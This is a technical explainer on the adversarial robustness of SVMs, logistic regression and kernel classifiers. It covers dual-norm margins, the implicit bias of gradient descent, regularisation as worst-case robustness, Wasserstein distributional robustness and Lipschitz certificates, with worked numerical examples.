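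In d dimensions, the l1 norm of a weight vector is between 1 and √d times its l2 norm, so the l-infinity distance can be smaller than the l2 distance by a factor of up to √d. The same factor appears in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025), which scales the perturbation size as 1/√d for l2 and 1/d for l-infinity. In the limit, the adversary could flip every label if the perturbations shrank more slowly than this, and would have no effect if they shrank faster.

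An SVM that penalises the l2 norm of the weights therefore maximises the wrong distance if the adversary is limited in l-infinity. Minimising the dual norm, ‖w‖₁, under the same constraints maximises the smallest l-infinity distance from a training input to the boundary. The example below uses a training set with one positive input at (2, 1) and one negative input at (−2, −1). In every row, the offset b is zero and both inputs are equally far from the boundary.

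| Norm of the weights that training minimises | Weights | l1 distance | l2 distance | l-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | (1/2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| l2 | (2/5, 1/5) | 2.5 | 2.24 | 1.67 |
| l-infinity | (1/3, 1/3) | 3 | 2.12 | 1.5 |

Each penalty gives the largest distance in its dual norm and does worse in the others.

The l1 penalty typically produces zero weights, as it did here. It grows by the same amount for each unit of weight on any coordinate. In this example, a unit of weight on the first coordinate adds 2 to the functional margin and a unit on the second adds only 1, so all the weight goes on the first. The l2 penalty uses the square of each weight, which is tiny when the weight is small, so the l2 solution puts a little weight on the second coordinate too. With more training inputs, the l1 solution may need more coordinates, but minimising ‖w‖₁ is a linear program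 that always has a solution with no more non-zero weights than training inputs. With 100 training images of 784 pixels, at least 684 weights can be zero. This sparsity is a weakness if the adversary can change a few pixels a lot, because the score depends on only a few pixels.

Sparse weights can also be the best choice for the whole distribution, without a training set or penalty. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) finds the linear classifier with the lowest adversarial risk for Gaussian classes centred at μ and −μ, under l-infinity perturbations of size ε. Its weights are the entries of μ, each moved towards zero by ε, or set to zero if its absolute value is below ε. For μ = (2, 0.5, 0.1) and ε = 0.3, the weights are (1.7, 0.2, 0). The best classifier ignores the third coordinate because the adversary can shift it by 0.3, while each class centre is only 0.1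 from zero.

### When is the l2 solution far from the most robust one?

Penalising the dual norm maximises the smallest distance from a training input to the boundary, but it doesn't always give the highest robust accuracy on new inputs. In *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) compared l1 and l2 penalties under l-infinity perturbations, assuming that some linear classifier labels every input robustly. They derived upper bounds on the robust error and evaluated them for sparse data (vectors with few non-zero entries) and dense data.

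| True weights | Inputs | Better penalty without perturbations | Better penalty as perturbations grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Sparse | Similar | l1 |
| Sparse | Dense | l1 | l1 |
| Dense | Sparse | l2 | l2 |
| Dense | Dense | Similar | Similar |

When the true weights and the inputs are both sparse, with k non-zero entries out of d, the perturbation part of the bound grows like εk for the l1 penalty and like ε√(kd) for the l2 penalty. For k = 10 and d = 10,000, that is 10ε against about 316ε. When the true weights are dense and the inputs are sparse, the l2 penalty has the better bound even though the perturbations are measured in l-infinity, because a small l1 norm describes dense weights poorly. Comparing upper bounds only predicts how the errors themselves compare, but simulations by Tsilivis and colleagues on synthetic data illustrate the same pattern.

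*On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (2024) avoids loose bounds by calculating the errors exactly in the limit where the number of inputs and the dimension grow together. The best penalty is often the dual norm of the perturbation, and the choice of penalty matters more as perturbations get larger. For l-infinity perturbations, the best penalty moves smoothly from l2 to l1 as the perturbation size increases, so an l2 SVM can be close to the best choice when the perturbations are very small but far from it when they are larger.

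According to Dohmatob, SVMs and logistic regression can miss the linear classifier with the lowest adversarial risk even with the right norm and unlimited data. Both minimise convex losses, and earlier work by Bao and colleagues showed that no convex loss reliably leads to that classifier. For example, when an input's two labels are equally likely and ‖w‖\* = 1, a score of 0 puts the input on the boundary, where the adversary can always cause an error. A score more than ε from 0 would halve the adversarial error, because the prediction would be right half the time. But a convex loss averaged over the two labels is never higher at 0 than at any other score, so minimising it doesn't push the input away from the boundary. Dohmatob notes an exception for separable data, the setting of the hard-margin SVM.

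His alternative is to minimise a smoothed version of the adversarial error, and to reduce the smoothing as the number of training inputs n grows. Under mild conditions, the resulting adversarial risk exceeds that of the best linear classifier by at most a constant times √(d log n / n). This bound assumes that training finds the global minimum of the smoothed objective, which is not convex. Dohmatob's algorithm is guaranteed only to reach a point where the gradient is zero, although in his experiments on small synthetic datasets that point was always the global minimum. In a two-dimensional test with unequal noise in the two coordinates, the method approached the best possible risk, while a version with fixed smoothing did not.

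### What gradient descent does without a penalty

Basic logistic regression does not penalise the weights. It minimises the sum of log(1 + exp(−yᵢ f(xᵢ))), which has no minimum on separable data because scaling up a separating weight vector always lowers it. The loss can approach zero with any boundary that separates the data. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent with a small enough step size still converges to one direction for the weights, that of the hard-margin SVM. This is an example of *implicit bias*, the tendency of a training algorithm to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

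Because of the exponential in the loss, an input with functional margin m contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to exp(−m) once the weights are large. An input with margin 10 contributes about 22,000 times as much as one with margin 20. The inputs nearest the boundary therefore make up almost all of each update, and the weight vector becomes a weighted sum of support vectors, as in an SVM.

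The direction converges very slowly. After t steps, the loss is of order 1/t, but the error in the direction is typically of order 1/log t. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss by a factor of about a thousand but only halves the error in the direction. A model with a tiny loss can therefore classify every training input correctly and still have a much smaller l2 distance than the SVM. The theorem also assumes a boundary through the origin. Adding a constant coordinate to handle the offset b makes gradient descent minimise ‖w‖₂² + b², which generally gives a different boundary from the SVM's.

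Faghri and colleagues combined their result on maximally robust classifiers with a known theorem about which norms different optimisers minimise. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, tends to the solution with the smallest l1 norm, which is the most robust to l-infinity perturbations of the training inputs. Sign gradient descent, which changes all weights by equal amounts, tends to the solution most robust to l1 perturbations. The choice of optimiser can thus have the same effect as a penalty on the weights, at least for linear models on separable data.

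In a simulation with Gaussian data, Tsilivis and colleagues found that gradient descent and coordinate descent generalised about equally well without perturbations. With l-infinity perturbations, robust accuracy dropped more between training data and new data for gradient descent than for coordinate descent.

In linear regression, the mismatch can leave a model arbitrarily far from the best possible robustness. Scetbon and Dohmatob (2023) proved in *Robust Linear Regression* that this can happen to gradient descent under norms that weigh directions unequally, even when it is stopped at the best time. For l2 perturbations, stopping at the right time brings it within a constant factor of the best possible robustness. Their example has true weights (1/√m, 1) and a norm under which the adversary can move the first coordinate more freely as m grows. A model that ignores the first coordinate loses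 little accuracy and becomes almost perfectly robust. Gradient descent from zero increases both weights in the same proportion, so no stopping time gives that model.

Adversarial training, which replaces each training input with its worst allowed perturbation, changes the direction that gradient descent favours. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, proved that for logistic regression under l-infinity perturbations of size c, gradient descent converges to the boundary whose l2 distance to the nearest *perturbed* training input is largest. Earlier proofs needed extremely small steps, but theirs covers any constant step size if some boundary through the origin separates the perturbed data.

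The boundary still depends on l2, so it may not be the most robust one in l-infinity. In the example with training inputs at (2, 1) and (−2, −1), the worst perturbation of size c = 0.5 moves the positive input to (1.5, 0.5), and the weights tend to the direction (3, 1). The l-infinity distance rises from 1.67 under ordinary training to 1.75, short of the maximum of 2. With 1 ≤ c < 2, the weights tend to the direction (1, 0), which reaches the maximum. Training may take very long to approach these limits. For any c and any number of steps, Feng and Paudice construct a dataset on which the adversarial loss after that many steps is still above its lowest possible value by an amount that depends only on c.

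## Is regularising an SVM the same as training it against perturbed data?

The SVM's penalty on large weights widens the gap between the classes when a flat boundary can separate the training data. For data that no flat boundary can separate, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) proved in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* that the penalty equals the extra hinge loss an adversary can cause by moving the training inputs, provided their total movement stays within one shared budget. Adversarial training gives each input its own budget, which makes it a different problem with different solutions.

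### One budget for the whole training set

Suppose an adversary who knows w and b may move each training input xᵢ by some δᵢ. The labels stay fixed, and the lengths of all the movements may add up to at most c. If no flat boundary separates the training data, then for every w and b

max { Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ + δᵢ)) : Σᵢ ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ c } = Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)) + c ‖w‖\*.

The two sides are the same function of w and b, so a classifier that minimises one also minimises the other.

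Half of the proof shows that, for any data, the adversary can't add more than c‖w‖\* to the total hinge loss. By the dual-norm inequality, moving xᵢ by δᵢ lowers its functional margin by at most ‖w‖\* ‖δᵢ‖, and the hinge loss never rises by more than the margin falls. The total loss therefore rises by at most ‖w‖\* Σᵢ ‖δᵢ‖, which is at most c‖w‖\*.

The other half shows that the adversary can add that much by using the whole budget on one input. Because the data are not separable, every choice of w and b leaves at least one training input with a functional margin of zero or less. Its hinge loss is at least 1, so any further fall in its margin adds the same amount to the loss. Moving this input by c in the most damaging direction therefore adds exactly c‖w‖\*. Moving an input with a margin above 1 would add less, because its loss stays at zero until its margin falls below 1.

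For example, take three inputs on the number line and a classifier with w = 2 and b = 0, so that the score is 2x.

| Input | Label | Functional margin | Hinge loss | Hinge loss after the worst move of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 2.6 |
| 0.4 | +1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Total | | | 2.2 | 3.4 |

With a shared budget of c = 0.3, the adversary can move the misclassified input from 0.5 to 0.8, which raises the total loss from 2.2 to 2.8. The increase is c‖w‖\* = 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, which matches the theorem. Using the budget on the input at 0.4, or splitting it between the two inputs, raises the loss by the same amount. If the adversary can instead move every input by 0.3, it can raise the total loss to 3.4.

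Since splitting the budget never helps the adversary, the theorem also covers an adversary who may move only one training input. It extends to limits on movement that differ by direction, and the penalty is then larger for weights on coordinates that can move further. Xu and colleagues interpret the common practice of rescaling all features to the same variance as an assumption that features with larger variance are also subject to larger disturbances.

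A standard SVM penalises ½‖w‖₂² instead of c‖w‖₂, but a solution of either problem also solves the other when c and the SVM's parameter C are suitably matched. Comparing the gradients of the two penalties gives c = ‖w‖₂/C, where w is the trained weight vector. On non-separable data, an SVM trained with C = 1 that ends up with ‖w‖₂ = 2 has minimised its worst-case loss under a total perturbation budget of 2, shared across all training inputs. With 1,000 inputs, this budget allows an average perturbation of only 0.002 per input.

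Someone who knows how noisy the data are can also choose c first. Xu and colleagues show that when the total disturbance is uncertain, training with c set to its expected value minimises the expected worst-case loss, because the penalty is linear in c. For 500 inputs with an average measurement error of 0.01, c would be 5.

### A budget for every input

Adversarial training lets each training input move by up to ε, whatever happens to the others. For a linear classifier, the worst movement lowers every functional margin by ε‖w‖\*, so the objective becomes

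Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ) + ε ‖w‖\*).

*Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proposes minimising this sum and notes that it is convex in w and b. The penalty is now inside the hinge, so it adds nothing to the loss for an input whose margin exceeds 1 + ε‖w‖\*. In the example, the input at 1 has a margin of 2, above the threshold of 1.6, so its loss is zero even under the worst perturbation. If every training input has a functional margin of 1 or less, all the hinges are active and the total penalty is nε‖w‖\* for n inputs, the same as for a shared budget of nε. Otherwise the total penalty is smaller with per-input budgets. In the example it is 1.2, compared with 1.8 for a shared budget of 0.9.

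Xu and colleagues object that separate budgets let the adversary move all the training inputs in the worst direction at once. This is overly cautious if the disturbance is neutral noise, and they cite earlier experiments in which an ordinary regularised SVM often did better. But an adversary who attacks a deployed classifier can perturb every input it receives, without reducing the budget for the next one. Robust accuracy is measured against these attacks one input at a time, so it corresponds to the separate budgets of adversarial training rather than the shared budget.

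The dual norm inside the loss has kinks, which make the objective hard to minimise with ordinary gradient methods. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2024) replaces the norm with an extra variable t that must be at least as large as the penalty. The loss is then smooth in w and t together. Each step follows the gradient and then moves to the nearest pair (w, t) that satisfies this constraint. After k steps, the objective is within a constant times 1/k of its minimum, or 1/k² with momentum, whereas the guarantee for the usual deep-learning approach is 1/√k. The method needs a smooth loss, such as the logistic loss or the squared hinge. With the plain hinge and l-infinity perturbations, the problem is a linear program, which standard solvers can handle.

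If a boundary keeps every training input more than ε away, large enough weights make its adversarial hinge loss exactly zero, so minimising this loss does not single out one such boundary. With the logistic loss, gradient descent makes the weights converge to a single direction, but slowly. Feng and Paudice proved that, under l-infinity perturbations, the error in the direction after t steps is at most of order ln ln t / ln t. They also give a two-input dataset on which the error approaches this ratio, and the ratio is still 0.19 at a million steps.

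### Separable data

On separable data, the regularised loss is still an upper bound on the worst-case loss with a shared budget, but the two can have different minimisers. Suppose the training set has a positive input at 2 and a negative input at −2, and the shared budget is c = 1. With w = 1 and b = 0, both functional margins are 2. Even if the adversary uses the whole budget on one input, that input's margin falls only to 1, so the worst-case hinge loss is zero. The regularised loss is 1, because the penalty c|w| is 1.

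The minimisers differ as well. The regularised loss has a single minimum of 0.5, at w = ½ and b = 0, which puts the boundary midway between the inputs. The worst-case loss is zero for any boundary strictly between −1 and 1 if the weight is large enough. For example, an adversary with a budget of 1 cannot move either input as far as a boundary at 0.9, so the robust problem does not favour the midpoint. On separable data, the penalty can therefore determine where the boundary lies when protection against a fixed total movement does not.

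This exception covers some of the most widely used SVMs. Xu and colleagues extend the theorem to kernels by letting the adversary move the feature vectors φ(xᵢ) and replacing ‖w‖\* with the RKHS norm. But a Gaussian kernel makes any set of distinct training inputs separable in feature space, so in general only the upper bound remains. The budget also limits how far the feature vectors move, and converting it into a limit on how far the inputs move takes a further step that depends on the kernel.

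### Worst-case loss and robust accuracy

Even where the equality is exact, it applies only to the hinge loss on the training set. Robust accuracy depends on how far new inputs are from the boundary, and the worst-case loss doesn't determine these distances even for the training inputs. In the three-input example, multiplying the weight by ten doesn't move the boundary, so robust accuracy on the training set stays at 2/3 for perturbations of size 0.3. But the unperturbed loss rises from 2.2 to 11, and the worst-case loss with a shared budget of 0.3 rises from 2.8 to 17.

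The per-input objective is more closely related to robust accuracy. The hinge loss is at least 1 whenever the prediction is wrong, so the average adversarial hinge loss is an upper bound on adversarial risk over the training set. The bound can be loose. In the original example it is 3.4/3, or about 1.13, while the adversarial risk is 1/3.

### Does robustness explain why SVMs generalise?

Xu and colleagues propose, based on their theorem, that SVMs have low error on new data because they are robust to small disturbances. The usual explanation is that penalising ‖w‖ restricts training to a simpler class of classifiers, whose training error is a reliable guide to their error on new data. To support their proposal, Xu and colleagues give a new proof that SVMs are consistent, meaning that the error tends to the Bayes error as the training set grows. *Gaussian Robust Classification* (2011) notes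 that this proof uses neither stability nor VC dimension, a standard measure of the complexity of a class of classifiers.

The proof treats new inputs as perturbed copies of the training inputs. Draw n training inputs and n test inputs from the same distribution on a bounded region, and divide the region into cells so small that any two points in a cell are at most c apart. Then pair each test input with an unused training input that has the same label and lies in the same cell, if there is one. Let γ be the share of test inputs left without a partner. Each paired test input is a training input that has moved by at most c, so the upper-bound half of the theorem's proof limits its extra loss to c‖w‖₂. Unpaired test inputs count as errors. Therefore

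test error ≤ γ + c‖w‖₂ + average hinge loss on the training set.

As n grows, each cell receives nearly equal numbers of training and test inputs, and γ tends to zero. If c also shrinks, but slowly enough that γ still tends to zero, and the kernel is rich enough to approximate any continuous function, the error tends to the Bayes error. For kernels with infinite-dimensional feature spaces, Xu and colleagues count cells in the input space and use the kernel's continuity to show that nearby inputs have nearby feature vectors.

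The argument is valid even for separable data, because it uses only the half of the theorem that holds for any data. But it is a much weaker explanation of how well SVMs do on realistic amounts of data. With T cells, counting each label separately, the probability that γ is at least λ is at most 2^(T+1) exp(−nλ²/8). Suppose the inputs are points in the unit square and ‖w‖₂ = 10. Keeping c‖w‖₂ to 0.1 requires c = 0.01 and about 40,000 cells. For λ = 0.1, the bound then falls below 1 only with more than about 22 million training inputs. In ten dimensions, it takes more than 10²⁸. Fewer inputs are enough if the data occupy only a few of the cells, but the number required still generally grows exponentially with the number of dimensions the data fill.

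The standard complexity-based bound does not grow with the number of dimensions. For weights with ‖w‖₂ ≤ B and inputs of length at most K, the expected hinge loss exceeds the training average by at most an amount of order BK/√n. In the two-dimensional example, with n = 22 million training inputs, BK/√n is about 0.003.

Xu and colleagues also describe a kernel that equals 1 for identical inputs and 0 otherwise. An SVM with this kernel can fit the training data, but it gives every new input the same label. They attribute the failure to a lack of robustness in the input space, since any two distinct inputs are √2 apart in feature space, however close they are in input space. Complexity explains the failure equally well. Fitting n inputs with functional margins of 1 and no offset requires an RKHS norm of √n, so BK/√n stays at 1 and the bound doesn't improve as n grows. The example shows that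 a penalty in feature space isn't enough by itself, but it doesn't favour robustness over complexity as the explanation.

The robustness argument has an advantage over complexity bounds when the test data come from a different source, because those bounds normally assume that training and test data come from the same distribution. If the test inputs are copies of the training inputs moved by a known total distance c, the total hinge loss rises by at most c‖w‖\*, without assuming random sampling. For ordinary test data, though, both arguments rely on a small weight norm, and the pairing proof does not show that robustness is the main reason SVMs generalise. It also does not imply robustness at any fixed perturbation size, because c has to shrink to zero.

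### From moved inputs to nearby distributions

A shared budget can also apply to a whole probability distribution. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. *Distributional robustness* at radius r means a low expected loss under every distribution within distance r of the training distribution μ. Write ℓ(x, y) for the loss at input x with label y, and Lip(ℓ) for its Lipschitz constant as a function of x. If labels cannot change, the worst expected loss satisfies

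sup { E_ν[ℓ] : ν within distance r of μ } ≤ E_μ[ℓ] + r Lip(ℓ),

because moving probability by an average of r changes the expected loss by at most r Lip(ℓ). For a linear SVM, Lip(ℓ) is ‖w‖\*, so the right-hand side is again the training loss plus a penalty on the weights. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) states that the two problems are equivalent for the hinge loss when inputs can lie anywhere in the space and labels are fixed. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) uses the same reduction to study the case in which an adversary has also corrupted some of the training data.

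The data no longer need to be non-separable, because the adversary can now move a small fraction of an input's probability a very long way. For the same inputs at 2 and −2, with w = 1, b = 0 and r = 0.5 (a total budget of 1 for the two inputs), moving 1% of the total probability from 2 to −48 uses the whole budget and raises the expected loss from 0 to 0.49. Moving a smaller fraction further brings the loss arbitrarily close to 0.5, the value of the penalty r‖w‖\*.

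Real inputs often have limits, as pixel values do. If inputs in this example must stay between −3 and 3, the adversary can do no worse than move 10% of the probability from 2 to −3. This gives an expected loss of 0.4, so the penalty overstates the worst case.

Cranko, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness*, proved the inequality for general distributions and a wide class of losses, and showed that it is an equality when the loss is convex in the input. They also bound the gap for other losses. Let ℓ° be the largest convex function that lies nowhere above ℓ. The gap is at most

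r Lip(ℓ) − max(0, r Lip(ℓ°) − E_μ[ℓ − ℓ°]).

With a Gaussian kernel, the score is bounded over the whole input space, and so is the hinge loss. The only convex functions that lie below the loss everywhere are therefore constants, so Lip(ℓ°) is zero and the bound allows a gap as large as the entire penalty.

Cranko and colleagues therefore also tested the gap by simulation. They built 100 Gaussian-kernel classifiers from MNIST images, using random coefficients, and compared each one's penalised loss with its adversarial loss. The two were close for l2 perturbations of size 3 and l-infinity perturbations of size 0.3. This is encouraging, but the classifiers were not trained, and they estimated the Lipschitz constants by numerical search, which can miss the steepest point. That would make the penalty too small and the gap look narrower than it is.

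The same paper connects the distributional problem with adversarial training. Moving every input by up to r is one way to move probability by an average of at most r, so

average adversarial loss at size r ≤ worst expected loss at radius r ≤ average loss + r Lip(ℓ).

In the three-input example with r = 0.3, the average adversarial loss is 1.13 and the penalised loss is 1.33. Adding a Lipschitz penalty to the loss gives an upper bound on the adversarial loss for both linear and nonlinear classifiers. The bound may be loose, and computing it requires the Lipschitz constant or an upper bound on that constant.

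A plain Lipschitz penalty also requires a loss that grows linearly. The squared hinge loss has no finite Lipschitz constant if inputs can lie anywhere, and an adversary limited only in the average distance it moves inputs can raise the expected loss without bound. *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) instead limits the root-mean-square movement to ε. The worst expected squared hinge loss is then (√M + ε‖w‖\*)², where M is the average squared hinge loss on the training data. For the three inputs above and ε = 0.1, this is about 1.85, compared with 1.35 without perturbations.

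### Kernel models with a budget for every input

With a nonlinear kernel, finding the worst movement of an input is generally intractable, because the score is a curved function of the input. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, avoid this by moving each feature vector by up to δ instead. They work with regression and squared loss, and the worst-case loss for each training example has a simple formula:

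( |y − f(x)| + δ‖f‖ )²,

where ‖f‖ is the RKHS norm. This is an upper bound on the worst loss over all input movements that shift the feature vector by at most δ. Ordinary kernel ridge regression adds a multiple of ‖f‖² outside the square.

Expanding the square shows why the position of the penalty matters. The cross term is 2δ|y − f(x)| ‖f‖, so the penalty on ‖f‖ grows with the error. Noisier data leave larger errors, so the method regularises more without needing an estimate of the noise. In ridge regression, the best penalty depends on the noise level, and people usually choose it by trying many values on held-out data. Ribeiro and colleagues prove error bounds for a δ that shrinks like 1/√n and does not depend on the noise level. In their experiments, this default often did about as well as ridge regression with a tuned penalty. These results concern prediction error in regression, so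 they don't give a robust accuracy for classifiers.

Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, argue that feature-space methods based on the bound of Xu and colleagues are often too conservative, and train against movements of the inputs themselves. They approximate the score near each training input by a straight line. A movement of size ε then changes the score by at most ε times the dual norm of its gradient. Since the slope of the logistic loss is never steeper than 1, they minimise

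Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ f(xᵢ))) + ε Σᵢ ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖\* + (λ/2)‖f‖²,

which is convex. For a linear score, the gradient is w at every input and the middle term becomes nε‖w‖\*, the penalty for a shared budget of nε. For a curved score, the gradient term charges for steepness at the training inputs, while the RKHS norm charges for the whole function. The straight-line approximation is reliable only for small ε, and it guarantees nothing about inputs far from the training data.

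This training made Gaussian-kernel classifiers more resistant to attack in Yadav and colleagues' experiments on image datasets. When they varied only the ordinary ridge penalty λ, robust accuracy changed little until λ became very large. Robustness then improved, but ordinary accuracy fell.

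## What does a bound on the Lipschitz constant guarantee?

Training that penalises steepness near the training inputs can make a classifier harder to attack, but it proves nothing about a new input. A known Lipschitz constant does. If the score f has Lipschitz constant L and f(x) is positive, then moving x by δ lowers the score by at most L‖δ‖, so

f(x + δ) ≥ f(x) − L‖δ‖,

which stays positive as long as ‖δ‖ < f(x)/L. The same argument with the signs reversed covers negative scores. The predicted label therefore cannot change within a distance of |f(x)|/L, whether or not the prediction is correct.

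We can compute this certificate at any input with a single evaluation of the score. It applies to any score whose Lipschitz constant we can bound, including those of kernel classifiers. For a linear score, L is ‖w‖\*, so the certificate equals the exact distance to the boundary. If we know only an upper bound on L, using it instead gives a valid but smaller certified distance.

### More than two labels

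With several labels, the prediction changes when another label's score overtakes the highest one, so the certificate depends on the gap between the two highest scores. If every score has Lipschitz constant L, this gap can shrink by at most 2L per unit of distance, because the highest score can fall by L while another rises by L. The certificate is therefore the gap divided by 2L.

A better bound is possible if L limits how far the whole vector of scores moves in l2. Two scores then cannot both change by the full L, and their difference changes by at most √2 L per unit of input distance. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the general version, which divides the gap by 2^(1/q) L when inputs and scores are both measured in the lp norm and q is the index of the dual norm. With L = 1 and a gap of 0.5, the certificate is 0.25 if L bounds each score separately and about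 0.35 if it bounds the whole vector in l2.

Either version can greatly underestimate the distance to the boundary when the scores rise and fall together. Suppose two labels have scores 51x and 49x on the number line. At x = 1 the gap is 2, and dividing it by the sum of the separate constants, 51 and 49, gives a certificate of only 0.02. The difference between the scores is 2x, which has a slope of 2, so using that slope instead gives a certificate of 1, the exact distance to the boundary at zero.

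Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, bound the differences directly, and only near the input. Let c be the predicted label at x, and let Lⱼ(R) be the largest dual norm of the gradient of f_c − fⱼ within distance R of x. For every R > 0, the label cannot change within

min { R, minⱼ (f_c(x) − fⱼ(x)) / Lⱼ(R) }.

Along a straight path that stays within R of x, the lead over label j shrinks by at most Lⱼ(R) per unit of distance. The certificate cannot exceed R because the scores may be steeper beyond that distance. A larger R allows a longer certificate but may include regions where the scores are steeper, so one searches for the R that gives the longest certificate.

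### How much a global constant can lose

A binary score that equals 100x between −0.01 and 0.01, 1 to the right of that interval and −1 to the left has a global Lipschitz constant of 100. At x = 1 the score is 1, so the global certificate is 0.01, although the boundary is at distance 1. The score is flat within 0.99 of this input, so the local certificate is 0.99.

Hein and Andriushchenko expect a good robust classifier to resemble this one, with nearly constant scores over large regions and sharp transitions between them. The global constant then depends only on the transitions. In their experiments on networks with one hidden layer, the certificate from global constants was on average 13% to 69% as long as the local one, depending on the dataset and the training method. However, the computation needed to bound the slopes around each input for the local certificate grows rapidly with the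 number of layers.

They also trained networks with a penalty on the squared gradients of the score differences at the training inputs. On MNIST, the penalty increased both the certificates and the size of the perturbations that attacks needed, with similar or better accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the certificates did not improve significantly.

The poor global certificate in the example comes from the choice of score, not from the boundary. The score f(x) = x assigns the same labels, but it has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and its certificate equals the exact distance to the boundary at every input.

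### Every boundary has a 1-Lipschitz score

The same replacement works for any binary classifier that uses both labels. Let s(x) be the distance from x to the decision boundary, taken as positive where the prediction is +1 and negative where it is −1. This *signed distance* has the same sign as the prediction everywhere off the boundary, and it is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that moving x changes s(x) by at most the distance moved.

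To prove this, take two inputs x and x′. If they have the same label, one route from x to the boundary goes through x′, so the distance from x is at most ‖x − x′‖ plus the distance from x′. The same holds with the inputs swapped, so the two distances differ by at most ‖x − x′‖. If the labels differ, s(x) and s(x′) have opposite signs, so their difference is the sum of the two distances to the boundary. The straight line between the inputs crosses the boundary at some point z, so that sum is at most ‖x − z‖ + ‖z − x′‖ = ‖x − x′‖.

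*Pay attention to your loss* (2021) proves a similar result for classifiers for which the inputs with each label form a closed set. The function it constructs also has a slope of exactly 1 almost everywhere.

A Lipschitz bound alone does not rule out any decision boundary, however jagged. Suppose the label alternates between stripes of width 0.001 on the number line. The signed distance to the boundary is then a zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1, and its absolute value never exceeds 0.0005. A classifier that uses this distance as its score has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its certificates cover perturbations of at most 0.0005, which is too small to be useful.

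The restriction comes from requiring both a small Lipschitz constant L and large scores on the data. If an input has a functional margin of at least 1 and L is at most 10, the input is at least 0.1 away from the boundary. The striped classifier would need an L of at least 2,000 to reach a score of 1 even at the centre of each stripe.

### Extending labels from the training data

Von Luxburg and Bousquet (2004), in *Distance-Based Classification with Lipschitz Functions*, built a training method on this pair of requirements. It needs only a metric space, which is a set with a distance between any two members. Strings are an example, with the number of edits that turn one into the other as the distance. The method chooses a score f to

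minimise L(f) subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training input xᵢ,

where L(f) is the Lipschitz constant. This is the hard-margin SVM problem with L(f) in place of ‖w‖₂. By the basic certificate, the label cannot change within 1/L(f) of any training input. Von Luxburg and Bousquet also map the metric space into a vector space, without changing any distances, in which f becomes a linear function with norm L(f). In that space, 1/L(f) is a margin in the same sense as for an SVM.

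Let D be the smallest distance between two training inputs with different labels. The score must change by at least 2 between them, so L cannot be below 2/D. To show that L = 2/D is achievable, set f(xᵢ) = yᵢ at the training inputs and extend f to the rest of the space. The McShane–Whitney theorem gives the smallest and largest extensions with the same constant:

lower(x) = maxᵢ ( yᵢ − L d(x, xᵢ) ),

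upper(x) = minᵢ ( yᵢ + L d(x, xᵢ) ),

where d is the distance. Each training input limits the score at x to the range yᵢ ± L d(x, xᵢ), and the formulas take the tightest of these limits. The best guaranteed distance is therefore 1/L = D/2.

The average of the two formulas predicts the same labels as the 1-nearest-neighbour rule, a result that Dong, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Metric Learning via Maximizing the Lipschitz Margin Ratio*, take from von Luxburg and Bousquet. To see why, let d₊ and d₋ be the distances from x to the nearest positive and negative training inputs. Only these two inputs matter in the formulas, so the average is

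½ [ min(1 + L d₊, −1 + L d₋) − min(−1 + L d₊, 1 + L d₋) ].

If d₊ < d₋, both entries in the first minimum are greater than −1 + L d₊, while the second minimum is at most −1 + L d₊, so the average is positive. By symmetry, the average is negative if d₋ < d₊.

The nearest-neighbour rule is one of several solutions. With a positive training input at 2 and a negative one at −2, D is 4 and L is 0.5. At x = 1 both formulas give 0.5, so every solution that equals the labels at the training inputs has that score there. At x = 5 the lower formula gives −0.5 and the upper one gives 2.5. A classifier that uses the lower formula therefore predicts −1 at 5, although the nearest training input is positive, and its Lipschitz constant is also 0.5. The solutions are guaranteed to agree on a label only within 1/L = 2 of a training input, and 5 is 3 away from the nearest one.

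Dong and colleagues also prove that, in Euclidean space, no continuous score that classifies every training input correctly can keep them all more than D/2 from the boundary. The nearest-neighbour rule achieves this maximum, but a linear SVM often doesn't. For example, with positive inputs at (−3, 0) and (3, 0) and a negative input at (0, 1), the SVM's boundary is 0.5 from each input, while the nearest-neighbour boundary is about 1.58 from each. However, the nearest-neighbour rule achieves this by fitting every training label, including wrong ones. Von Luxburg and Bousquet recommend searching a smaller set of functions to avoid overfitting. If that set contains only linear functions in a kernel's feature space, the solution is the SVM's.

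### Can a classifier be both accurate and robust on separated classes?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, applied the same idea to all possible inputs instead of a training set. They call a distribution r-separated if inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. They prove that for any such distribution, some classifier has perfect accuracy and perfect robust accuracy at size r, and its scores are Lipschitz near the data with constant 1/r.

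The proof constructs the classifier. It gives label i the score

fᵢ(x) = (distance from x to the nearest possible input of class i) / r

and predicts the label with the *lowest* score. By the triangle inequality, moving x by less than r changes each score by less than 1. At an input of class y, the score for y is 0 and every other score is at least 2. After the movement, the score for y is still below 1 and the others are above 1, so the prediction remains y.

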